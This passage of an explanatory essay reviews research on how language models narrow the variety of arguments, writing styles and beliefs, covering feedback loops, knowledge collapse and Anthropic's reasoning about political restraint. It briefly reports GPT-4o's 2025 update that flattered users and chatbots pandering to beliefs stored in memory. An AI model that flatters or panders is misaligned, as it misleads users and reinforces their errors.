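| Essays that take a strong stance on yes-or-no questions | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

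In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated arguments for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same position. The others raised points that no model produced unprompted, including that ideas of cleanliness differ between societies.

The 3.4% figure overstates the contrast between people and models. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument before comparing the five models, which discarded any variety within a model. An editor who commissions a debate also presumably looks for writers who will disagree, so the human essays are probably more varied than the opinions of nine people picked at random. But neither point explains why five companies' models so often settled on the same argument. Someone who asks Claude to check ChatGPT's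 opinion on a public question will often get the same opinion.

Asking the models for variety made their arguments more varied but didn't reproduce the human range. Gemini's arguments became more distinctive than people's, with 82% unique, but they covered only 55% of the different arguments the human writers had made. Much of the added variety came from points no human had raised. Together, the five models recovered 98% of the arguments that several writers shared but only 68% of those that a single writer made.

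Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, including some that developers use to represent human preferences in training. All six rated essays with common arguments above essays with rare ones in 59% to 75% of debates, although the weakest of these results could have been due to chance. Training a model with such evaluators would reward it for settling on the usual argument.

### Famous physicists and climate solutions

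For some questions, researchers can list the valid answers and count how many a model gives. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define coverage as the share of all valid answers that appear in a model's output. They asked frontier models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave Euclid's proof every time, though mathematicians know at least 200 others.

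Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which users get by default, from latent diversity, which appears only when someone keeps asking for answers the model hasn't yet given. For some models, accessible diversity was as little as 1% of latent diversity. Raising the temperature did little to close the gap, but with ten answers per prompt, asking for alternatives in follow-up messages or for several answers at once produced dozens more names across the prompts. So the weights often contain more possible answers than a single ordinary response shows. When pressed for more, though, some models began to offer invalid names.

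This study didn't compare the models with people, so the 6% shows that the models use little of the available range, but not that they use less of it than people do. A hundred people asked to write about a famous physicist might also produce many essays on Einstein.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared base models, which had learned only to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models, which had also gone through the later stages of training. The study used eight families of open models and 64 wordings of a request to name, in one sentence, the best or most promising solution to climate change. Renewable energy appeared much more often in the post-trained models' answers, while political change and alternative economic systems nearly disappeared. In answers about poverty and homelessness, post-training made universal basic income and retraining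 more common, and landlord and pension reform less common.

The paper describes renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in answers from the large post-trained models than in answers from the small base ones. That figure is an odds ratio (about 45), like the one that inflated the press reports on wind turbines. If renewable energy appeared in 20% of the base model's answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise its share to about 92%, or between four and five times as often.

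The question also encouraged a narrow answer. If one solution really is the best, a model asked to name the best solution in one sentence should keep giving the same answer. The disappearance of political solutions is harder to defend this way, because people disagree about them partly because their values differ. The newer commercial models in the study also mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the open ones did, so the solutions a model favours depend on its developer as well as on post-training in general.

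### The dispute over an "artificial hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known source for the claim that models are all alike. Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests from real users and found that individual models repeat themselves and that different companies' models produce similar content. In their main example, answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two groups.

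Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this result. They sorted the metaphors by what each one compares time to, and found more than two groups. They also objected to the original baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a cake recipe, whoever writes them. With a stricter baseline, the effect shrank but didn't vanish. They also showed that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that developers would have to change the training. They left open whether the hivemind is real.

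Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from what they compare the models with. GPT-5 looks fairly varied compared with a web search, while the 2025 models look very uniform compared with invited essayists, and both findings can be true. The results agree on model size, since Peter and colleagues also found less variety in larger models. The most useful comparison for judging influence is with people doing the same task, and the models tend to be less varied than those people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) likewise reports that models agree more than human readers do about what is important in a text.

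An exception comes from a longer task. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, each make 20 independent attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Dozens of human teams had already analysed the same data. Codex tried about as many statistical approaches per attempt as the human teams, and Claude Code tried about three times as many, with broadly similar estimates. A long analysis has many points at which a different choice changes the method. But a count of approaches per attempt shows only that each run was thorough. Two researchers using the same agent could still end up with the same set of methods.

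### The case that people will follow

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, present the fullest case that uniform answers make users more alike. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word favours likely continuations, so it produces fewer rare expressions and unusual ideas. Its training text over-represents English-speaking, wealthier people, so it favours their ways of writing and thinking. Users then pick up these patterns as they use the model to write, solve problems and look for ideas.

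The review covers language, perspective and reasoning, and warns that models may shape how people think as well as how they write. For example, it suggests that models which set out every step in order may discourage people from thinking by intuition or association. Its best argument is about scale. Ideas come to people partly through cues in their surroundings, and those surroundings used to differ, but a widely used chatbot gives millions of people the same cue.

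The evidence is weaker for effects on thought than for effects on language. The research that Sourati and colleagues cite on perspectives is largely about the opinions that models express, or how badly they imitate the opinions of particular groups. It gives reason to expect an effect on users but doesn't measure one. The claim that people absorb what they read also needs an estimate of how much they absorb, because most of the effect of even a deliberately persuasive conversation fades within months.

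### Stories, essays and speech

There is good evidence that people produce more similar writing when a model helps them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers in human–computer interaction, summarises three controlled experiments. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers access to ideas from a model, and those writers' stories were individually better but more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays varied less between authors when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found the same for brainstorming, although each participant felt more productive.

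Each writer in such an experiment may have made a sensible choice, because the result was a better story. The loss of variety shows up only when someone reads all the stories together, so users are unlikely to notice it and have little reason to avoid it.

Padmakumar and He attribute the loss of variety in their experiment to the model, which contributed less varied text than the people did. If a model writes a third of every essay and people write the rest as they always would, the essays become more alike even though no writer has changed. An experiment that measures only the finished text can't distinguish this from a change in the writers.

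The field data have the same weakness on a larger scale, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate what people wrote themselves from what they pasted. The results are also mainly about style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that writing styles had become less varied across social media, news and scientific papers since ChatGPT's release. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Nature Asia, AI rewriting weakens some of the language patterns that reveal a writer's personal characteristics but preserves others. Another study, of 880,000 texts, found that style converged and became simpler while the core content stayed the same.

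Sharing a model probably affects some users' writing more than others'. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research finding that students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to a model's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale. If so, people who find writing hard will lose their own voice first. Using a different company's chatbot may not prevent this, because the same paper reports that texts converge in style even when the writers use models from different developers.

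The evidence that users come to speak alike is weak. Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) argues that people may pick up habits from chatbots. It mentions research at the University of Coruña showing that machine-generated text has a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentence lengths than human speech, but that research doesn't show that chatbots change how their users speak. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites studies that found more words typical of AI in academic presentations as well as papers, though speakers reading chatbot-drafted scripts would produce the same pattern. A review by Sourati and colleagues cites a finding that voice assistants lead some people to soften their accents, but they may do this only so that the machine understands them, and may stop when they talk to a friend.

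### What programmers copy and what they keep

Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because a program's method doesn't depend on the names used in it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026.

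He began with the number that programmers choose as the seed for random draws. They generally treat the choice as unimportant, and many used 42 as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* long before chatbots existed. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release, and it rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in his regression that is the amount added to the earlier rate.)

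To see whether the convergence extended to the programmers' approach, he hid the seeds and comments and compared programs within each contest in two ways. One measure compares the literal code, such as names and commands. The other uses a model that converts each program into a list of numbers, so that programs with the same purpose and method get similar lists. The literal code became more alike, but the change in approach was too small to distinguish from chance. The same held for programmers who had been entering contests since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the result.

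Burtch concludes that AI tools are standardising how contestants express their solutions but not the strategies they use. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly trend in his simplest measure, the average distance between programs, shifted down by 0.0017 for literal code and by 0.0007 for approach. Distances in approach had been rising slightly before, so afterwards they fell by only about 0.0002 a month. But the margin of error on the shift in approach runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so the trend in approach could have shifted as much as the trend in literal code. The difference shows up better in his other measure, which counts the independent directions in which a contest's programs vary, using the same exponential formula as Hill-Shannon diversity. It fell clearly for literal code but not for approach.

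Burtch also trained a program to recognise comments written by AI. Contests with more of these comments had more similar code. Their approaches were also somewhat more similar, but the increase was about half as large. It is therefore safer to say that approaches converged less than code did than to say they didn't converge at all.

Variable names and the routines for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm didn't. Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of the choices they care about and let the model fill in the rest with its defaults. He cites a consistent result from an experiment with students, in which ChatGPT polished their solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

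The effect of a shared model on users' beliefs may depend on what they ask it to do. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter to a newspaper has already decided what to argue, while someone who asks whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre leaves the argument to the model. About half of ChatGPT messages are questions of some kind. Kaggle contests may show less convergence of ideas than everyday questions would, because Kaggle rewards people for finding something their rivals missed, and people asking about road charges have no similar incentive.

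Defaults that are harmless for one user can still have a combined effect when many users adopt them. In contests where the programs were more alike, scores dropped more between the provisional results, which contestants could see as they worked, and the final results on hidden data. This is only a correlation, but it would be expected if many contestants had fitted their programs to the same quirks of the visible data.

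### When agreement is an improvement

Low diversity is good when a question has one right answer. In the earlier example, one claim has a share of 0.85 and three others have 0.05 each. Suppose these are people's beliefs about whether antibiotics cure colds, and only the common belief is true. If a chatbot corrects the 15% of people who are wrong, D falls from 1.8 to 1 and the population is better informed.

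Peter and colleagues make a similar point about post-training, which narrows a model's output partly by removing abuse and falsehood. Kirsten and colleagues say that a standard answer is often appropriate and that narrowness becomes a problem when people want to learn, explore or compare. A student who sees only Euclid's proof has a correct proof but misses techniques that would help with other problems. They add that one person is no worse off for reading about Einstein, but if millions of people ask for an example of a physicist and nearly all get him, other physicists become harder to come across.

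Many questions involve both facts and value judgments. Ibuprofen's interaction with warfarin is settled, but whether to accept a small risk for pain relief depends partly on the patient. A good chatbot would give Anna and Karim the same facts about the drug and leave them free to weigh the risk differently. Similarly, evidence should lead people to agree on how a carbon tax affects emissions, but not on how to share its cost fairly.

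People can also agree too early, as in the example of the two exercises for back pain. Kirsten and colleagues cite the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who argued that communities that converge too quickly can settle on an inferior theory. By that argument, narrowness does the most harm on open scientific questions, where an answer may seem settled too soon.

### Telling shared beliefs from shared wording

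Nearly all the evidence on people concerns things they made with a model's help. To find out what people believe, researchers would have to question them without the model. They could randomly assign people to look things up with either one chatbot or an ordinary web search for several weeks, then question both groups without either tool. The questions should cover settled facts, open questions and matters of value, because convergence on settled facts mostly reflects people learning them.

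If the chatbot group wrote similar essays during the trial but afterwards gave answers as varied as the search group's, only their wording had converged. If they explained themselves in their own words but reached the same conclusions for the same reasons, their beliefs had converged too. Asking each person to name a physicist would show whether Einstein's dominance in the answers had carried over into what they remembered.

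Shared wording still matters because it can turn into shared belief. In the autocomplete experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, the opinions of people who wrote with slanted suggestions moved towards that slant. However, the experiment measured the direction in which opinions moved, and we can infer little from that about how much opinions varied between people.

The difference is easy to calculate. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way from their own opinion x to the model's position m, each new opinion is

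(1 − w)x + wm

and the standard deviation of opinions shrinks by the factor 1 − w. Suppose that opinions on a 100-point scale average 45 with a standard deviation of 25, and that the model's position is 70. If everyone moves a tenth of the way there, the average rises by 2.5 points and the standard deviation falls to 22.5. If everyone instead moves up by 2.5 points wherever they started, the average rises just as much and the standard deviation stays at 25. An experiment that reports only the average can't tell these two populations apart.

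Persuasion researchers could often check whether conversations with a model make people's opinions more alike by using data they already have. They would compare the spread of opinions in the treated and control groups after the conversation. Small changes would be hard to detect. If opinions follow a bell curve, an experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the standard deviation, and nearly 20,000 in each group for a 2% fall.

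A third group using a different company's chatbot would help identify the cause. If each chatbot's users came to resemble one another but not the other chatbot's users, each model would be shifting its users towards its own position. If both groups of chatbot users moved towards the same position and the search group didn't, the cause would be something the models have in common, and persuading people to switch chatbots would do little to restore the lost variety.

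## What happens when the model learns from the people it has influenced

A chatbot's position on a question can change, because developers regularly replace the model behind it. If Anna picks up an argument from a chatbot and repeats it on her blog, the developer may train the next version on her post, or on her chats and ratings. In each case, the training process treats the argument as a person's contribution, although it came from the previous version.

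This loop has operated through ratings at least once, when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before the April 2025 update that made it flatter users. Published text usually takes longer to reach a model, because a developer has to collect it and train a new model. Web search is faster because it requires no retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates chatbots that retrieve pages containing their own earlier answers.

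### Ten rounds of averaging

Suppose, for illustration, that people hold opinions on a 100-point scale and all use the same chatbot. In each round, which might be the lifetime of one model version, each person moves 5% of the way towards the chatbot's position. The gap between any two people therefore shrinks to 95% of its size, whatever the chatbot's position. After ten rounds, the gap is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original size. The variance depends on the squares of these gaps, so about 36% of it remains.

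Now suppose the chatbot personalises its answers by moving 80% of the way from its default position towards each user. Each user is then a fifth as far from the chatbot's answer as from the default position, so they move 1% of the way to the default each round instead of 5%. After ten rounds, about 82% of the variance remains (0.99²⁰).

A biased chatbot also moves the average. The table compares three chatbots that start out five points above the average user.

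| Chatbot | Variance left after 10 rounds | Average opinion after 10 rounds | Average opinion after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, always at 50 | 36% | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Shared, retrained each round to 5 points above its users' average | 36% | 47.5 | 70.0 |
| Personalised, 80% of the way from 50 to each user | 82% | 45.5 | 48.2 |

The chatbot that stays at 50 can raise its users' average from 45 to 50 but no further. The retrained one moves ahead of its users again with each new version, so a lean of five points eventually shifts them by 25. This happens only if the lean survives retraining, for instance because the developer's guidelines produce it every time. If each new version matched its users' average, that average would stay at 45.

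Retraining does not change the variance. In this example, people become more alike because they share a chatbot, and retraining affects only where they end up.

Personalisation slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it. Even with the personalised chatbot, only 13% of the variance would remain after 100 rounds, because nothing in the example pulls people back towards their own views. In the persuasion experiments, people did move back, and most of the effect of a conversation faded within months.

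### Writers who keep some of their own style

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* analyses a similar process for writing style and includes a pull of this kind. Each writer has a preferred style and never gives it up completely. The paper proves that the differences between writers settle at a fixed fraction of the differences between their preferred styles. If the chatbot's style has the same weight λ for every writer, that fraction is

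1 − λ with a shared chatbot, and

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) with personalised ones,

where ρ is the share of each chatbot's new training material that comes from its own user rather than from everyone. With λ at 0.25 and ρ at 0.8, writers keep 75% of their differences with a shared chatbot and 94% with personalised ones. The formula for a shared chatbot is the same whether or not the developer retrains it, as in the averaging example.

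The paper also reports simulations of 100 writers with invented styles. After 200 steps, the diversity score was about 0.057 when ρ was 0 and 0.171 when ρ was 1. Neither the proofs nor the simulations use data from real writers, and both leave out other influences on style, such as colleagues and books.

Another proof in the paper concerns why writers would conform. Suppose that each writer gives a weight of 2 to the clarity that comes with the chatbot's style, 1 to keeping his own style and 1 to standing out from others. By the paper's formulas, each would move halfway to the chatbot's style, though the group would be better off if nobody moved. A writer who conforms also makes the others less distinctive, but has no reason to take that into account.

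### How repeated double counting can fix a false belief

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether the loop could leave a whole population confident of something false. In their mathematical model, many people and one chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements, which are noisy but right on average. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns from each person's inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

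Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a wrong value if

n × a × b > 1

where n is the number of users, a is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and b is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. Below that threshold, the group reaches the right value. New measurements can't rescue a group above it, because evidence accumulates at a steady rate while the double counting makes confidence grow like compound interest. Errors in the early measurements soon outweigh everything that people measure later.

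With 100 users, a and b need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. Whether a chatbot with a billion users would cross it depends on how the chatbot combines their beliefs. If it averages them, so that a is 1/n, the condition becomes b > 1, and users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues similarly point out that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the final belief would be, and a group could lock in an estimate that was nearly right.

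They then ran a simulation in which copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, stood in for 100 people debating topics from a Reddit forum. Another copy acted as an adviser that had access to everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new evidence, and the same model generated all their replies, so real people might well not converge like this.

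Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. If each version learned from earlier users and narrowed their ideas further, the variety of ideas in users' messages should turn downwards when a new version arrives. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, variety turned downwards at all three version changes. Over the whole period, however, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount.

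Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happen. Even a clear drop would show only that the new version affected people differently from the old one, not that it had learned its narrowness from earlier users.

### When people stop finding things out for themselves

A chatbot can also narrow knowledge by making some of it much easier to get than the rest. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available and worth having. The definition includes what people think because an archive adds nothing to their knowledge if they all consider it too much trouble to visit.

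In his simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped curve whose thin tails stand for unusual knowledge. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from anywhere on the curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 samples. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to return to the tails once others neglect them.

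With no discount on AI samples, public knowledge ended up 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 20% discount the distance was 0.22, and with a 50% discount it was 0.40. (Peterson describes these as 2.3 and 3.2 times as far from the truth, but the second pair of distances implies more than four times.)

These results depend on strong assumptions. The AI's samples cover only a little more than half of the curve, and every ten rounds a new generation treats existing public knowledge as all there is to know. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails but doesn't keep getting narrower. The effect is minimal if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the middle, and smaller if people learn quickly which samples are valuable.

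Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a bleaker result. Someone who studies investing to plan her pension learns about her own needs and about how markets work. She can share the general part with others, but she doesn't consider their benefit when she decides how hard to study. A chatbot that tells her exactly what to buy removes much of her reason to study. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can eventually shrink to nothing if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort as it improves. In their model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

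*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure how readily people cut their effort, and that nobody can tell whether the result applies without that measurement. It also objects to their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. The original paper includes an extension that partly answers this second objection, in which general knowledge still shrinks but doesn't disappear if AI generates some useful data of its own.

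*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes a feedback loop that limits itself. It draws on Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about animals and people who can either learn something themselves or copy others. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes effort equivalent to 0.2. A person who finds out gains 0.8, so asking a free chatbot is better as long as it is right more than 80% of the time. As more people ask instead of finding out for themselves, less new knowledge reaches the next model. Its accuracy falls to 80%, where asking no longer has an advantage, so some people keep finding out for themselves. The paradox is that people are then no better off on average than if the chatbot didn't exist. Users can escape it by checking answers and finding out for themselves when a check fails, provided checking takes little enough effort.

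These theories differ on what people do once knowledge becomes scarce. In Le's and Peterson's theories, scarcity makes seeking knowledge more rewarding, so some people return to it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, a person who lacks general knowledge also gets less from studying her own situation, so she studies even less. Their argument seems strongest for subjects that are hard to start without a teacher or a textbook. It seems weaker for questions like whether a chatbot is wrong about ibuprofen, because a patient who suspects an error can still ask a pharmacist.

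### Language models trained on their own output

Experiments with real language models show what happens when little new human text arrives. Le trained a very simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He then trained 12 further generations, each on text generated by the one before, and counted how many of the rarer words remained.

| Training text for each new generation | Rarer words left after 12 generations |
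|---|---|
| Only the previous generation's output | 20% |
| 10% new human text | 49% |
| 30% new human text | 75% |
| 50% new human text | 86% |
| All earlier training text, kept and added to | 100% |

Rare words disappear because each generation is trained on only a sample of the last one's possible output, and a word missing from one sample cannot appear in the next. Including even a little human text makes the decline level off. A more capable model, with 125 million weights, kept 59% of the rarer words after ten generations of training on its own output, probably because each generation started again from weights that already encoded them.

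Facts can also go out of date while models copy them. Le's formula for the share of facts that a line of models eventually gets right is

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u))

where φ is the chance that new human text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it and u is the chance that it changes between generations. With φ at 0.3, σ at 0.9 and u at 0.1, the models end up with 69% of the facts. If people write less and φ drops to 0.1, they end up with 37%. Le tested the formula on a model that had to learn 2,000 invented facts, some of which kept changing. For the less common facts, its predictions were within about three percentage points on average.

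Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models degrades less than a single model when trained on its own output. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. They then pooled everything the copies wrote and divided it among them again for the next round of training. A single model did best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four was best at predicting real text. With a larger model, the group of 16 was best. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text helped, mainly when there was only one model, but barely changed which group size was best.

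Even the larger model had only 350 million weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and no people took part. The advantage came from training the models on different text. Commercial developers train on much of the same web text, and their chatbots often give the same argument, so having more companies wouldn't automatically bring the same benefit.

### How far the loop has closed

The best estimate of how much of the web is machine-written comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to train models, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.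 At the faster rate, it would pass half in late 2029.

This figure doesn't measure how much of a model's training text carries an earlier model's ideas. It includes pages that people wrote and AI only polished, and it leaves out pages that people wrote themselves after getting the substance from a chatbot. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. A detector would classify the article as human-written even though the chatbot chose the films.

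Developers can choose what to train on, and some parts of the web contain less AI text than others. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as those of large institutions and publishers, compared with 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones. The leading developers publish little about how they select text, so outsiders can't tell how much AI text they remove.

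Filtering can also make the loss of rare words worse. In a test on Darwin's text, Le kept only the machine-written sentences that looked most plausible compared with human text. Just 2% of the rarer words survived, a tenth as many as with no filter, because plausible sentences are usually common ones. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them, but the resulting model was worse at predicting human text than one trained without a filter.

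New human evidence keeps arriving as researchers publish trials and reporters cover events, and web search can put their work into an answer the same day. Most of the web is still free of AI text, and in Le's experiments much smaller shares of human text than that were enough to stop the decline. But Le's human text came from a book that no chatbot had influenced, and chatbots have influenced some of what people write now. The supply of new human text may also be shrinking in places. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

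So far, the trends in chatbots' answers don't look like collapse. In most of the model families researchers compared, the claims in those answers became more varied between late 2022 and 2025, while AI text on the web increased. Better training and larger samples of human text could be hiding some effect of the loop, but they evidently outweighed it. Human writing has become more uniform in style since ChatGPT's release, as the theories would predict, but people pasting in chatbot text could explain this without any loop.

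### Personalisation preserves errors as well as variety

In the averaging example, a personalised chatbot preserved much more of people's variety. By the same arithmetic, it also preserves more of their mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 70, the chatbot's default answer is also 70, and Karim starts at 20. After ten rounds, his error falls from 50 points to 30 with the shared chatbot, but only to 45 with the personalised one. If the default answer is wrong, personalisation gives the same degree of protection to users who started out right.

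Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a chatbot merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, though their formula suggests that the small ones are harder to get stuck in. With one user, n is 1, so Karim and the chatbot get stuck only if a × b exceeds 1, which requires one of them to give the other's belief more weight than their own. But a chatbot that panders to beliefs stored in its memory, as many did in tests, gives Karim's belief a lot of weight.

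A simulation of scientific research shows how personalisation can preserve variety without this drawback. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, modelled 100 researchers who each make 20 yes-or-no choices about how to study a problem. The value of each choice depends on several of the others, and an AI system can advise on ten of them. They compared three kinds of advice:

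- Uniform advice recommends the ten choices of whoever is currently doing best. It reduced the variety of approaches during the search by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when those ten choices had little to do with the other ten, and it worked best when researchers used it in moderation and had narrow expertise of their own.
- Randomised advice copies someone from the top tenth instead. It helped in much the same cases as uniform advice, because it too ignored the rest of a researcher's project.
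- Personalised advice picks the one change that would most improve the researcher's own project. It helped under a much wider range of conditions and, when researchers used it sparingly, kept variety about as high as it was without AI or slightly higher.

The personalised adviser is highly idealised, because the program can calculate exactly how good every change would be. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same pattern. Both versions base their advice on the researcher's situation and ignore his opinions about which approach is best. Researchers got different advice because different changes were better for them.

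A chatbot would have to make the same distinction using notes about its users, which are often ambiguous. "Takes warfarin" describes Karim's situation and should change the advice he gets. "Thinks ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" records a mistaken belief that the chatbot should correct. But "avoids ibuprofen" could come from a doctor's instruction or from something he misread online, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which.

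## What developers and governments require of a model that speaks to everyone

A chatbot could have the same note, such as "avoids ibuprofen", saved for thousands of users, and training has to give it a way to answer them all. Developers have begun to publish the principles they train for, and governments have started to add their own requirements.

### A thousand people send the same message

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the written principles the company uses to train its model Claude, gives the most explicit reasoning about this. Anthropic introduced the text in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, which warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Because people with different needs and intentions send Claude the same words, Anthropic regards Claude's decisions about how to reply as "more like *policies* than individual choices". It wants Claude to imagine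 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the reply that works best across all of them.

If 1,000 strangers send a language model identical words with no other context, the model cannot help the honest ones and refuse the rest.

Anthropic gives the example of 1,000 users asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few might want to hurt someone, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident. The information is easy to find, so an answer would give those few very little help, and a refusal would insult everyone else. Claude should therefore explain which products not to mix and why. Fewer innocent people would ask for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, so Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate over that request even if the sender could find the instructions elsewhere.

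The reasoning fits in one line, though Anthropic doesn't write it as a formula. Suppose m of the 1,000 senders mean harm, each of the others gains b from an answer, and each ill-meaning sender can do h more harm with the answer than without it. Answering beats refusing if

(1,000 − m) × b > m × h

If m is 10, Claude should answer unless the extra harm per ill-meaning sender is more than 99 times the benefit to an ordinary one. For a warning already printed on the bottle, h is close to zero. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, h is so large that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. The formula also covers the opposite case in the constitution, where Claude should help even though most senders mean ill, because they can do little damage.

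The weak point is m, the number of the 1,000 who mean harm, because nobody tells the model what it is. The model has to guess from the wording of the request, and one added detail can change the guess completely. For example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who adds that he wants to kill his sister with it.

### The same method on a political question

Anthropic doesn't work through a political example this way, but the same method applies. The 1,000 people who send the message "Should we raise the minimum wage?" might include a student with an essay due, a cleaner on the minimum wage, a café owner who employs three people, and a voter who hasn't decided. They differ in what they value and what they need to know, but hardly any of them mean harm, so counting those who do doesn't help the model decide how to answer.

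Claude could answer yes and give its reasons. That would suit the voter who wants a verdict, but it would push all 1,000 people the same way. If the push were as large as the one GPT-4o's default history summaries may have given readers, about 56 people in an evenly divided group of 1,000 would change sides. Claude could also reply that the question is complicated and people disagree, which would avoid pushing anyone but wouldn't help them either.

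A third reply would serve the group better. In it, Claude would report what studies have found about jobs and pay, and how large a rise those studies cover. It would separate disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about how to weigh the cleaner's income against the café's survival. The cleaner and the café owner could both use this reply and still vote differently. Claude would still have some influence, since it has to choose which study to mention first, but it would leave the value judgment to the reader.

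If 1,000 people send Claude the message "Give me the best case for raising the minimum wage", they all want one side, and Claude should supply it. They should all get the same figure if they ask "Did unemployment go up after the last rise?"

### Why Anthropic wants Claude to hold back

Anthropic argues for restraint because Claude talks with a great many people at once, and nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. A columnist who favours a higher minimum wage reaches readers who chose that newspaper, and other columnists argue back, while copies of one model all influence people in the same direction, often people who didn't ask for an opinion.

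Most of the effect of one persuasive conversation fades, and nobody has measured the effect of a mild slant repeated over years, so Anthropic's restraint about Claude sharing political opinions is best understood as a precaution. Users lose fairly little by it, because most people who ask about the minimum wage don't need to know how Claude would vote.

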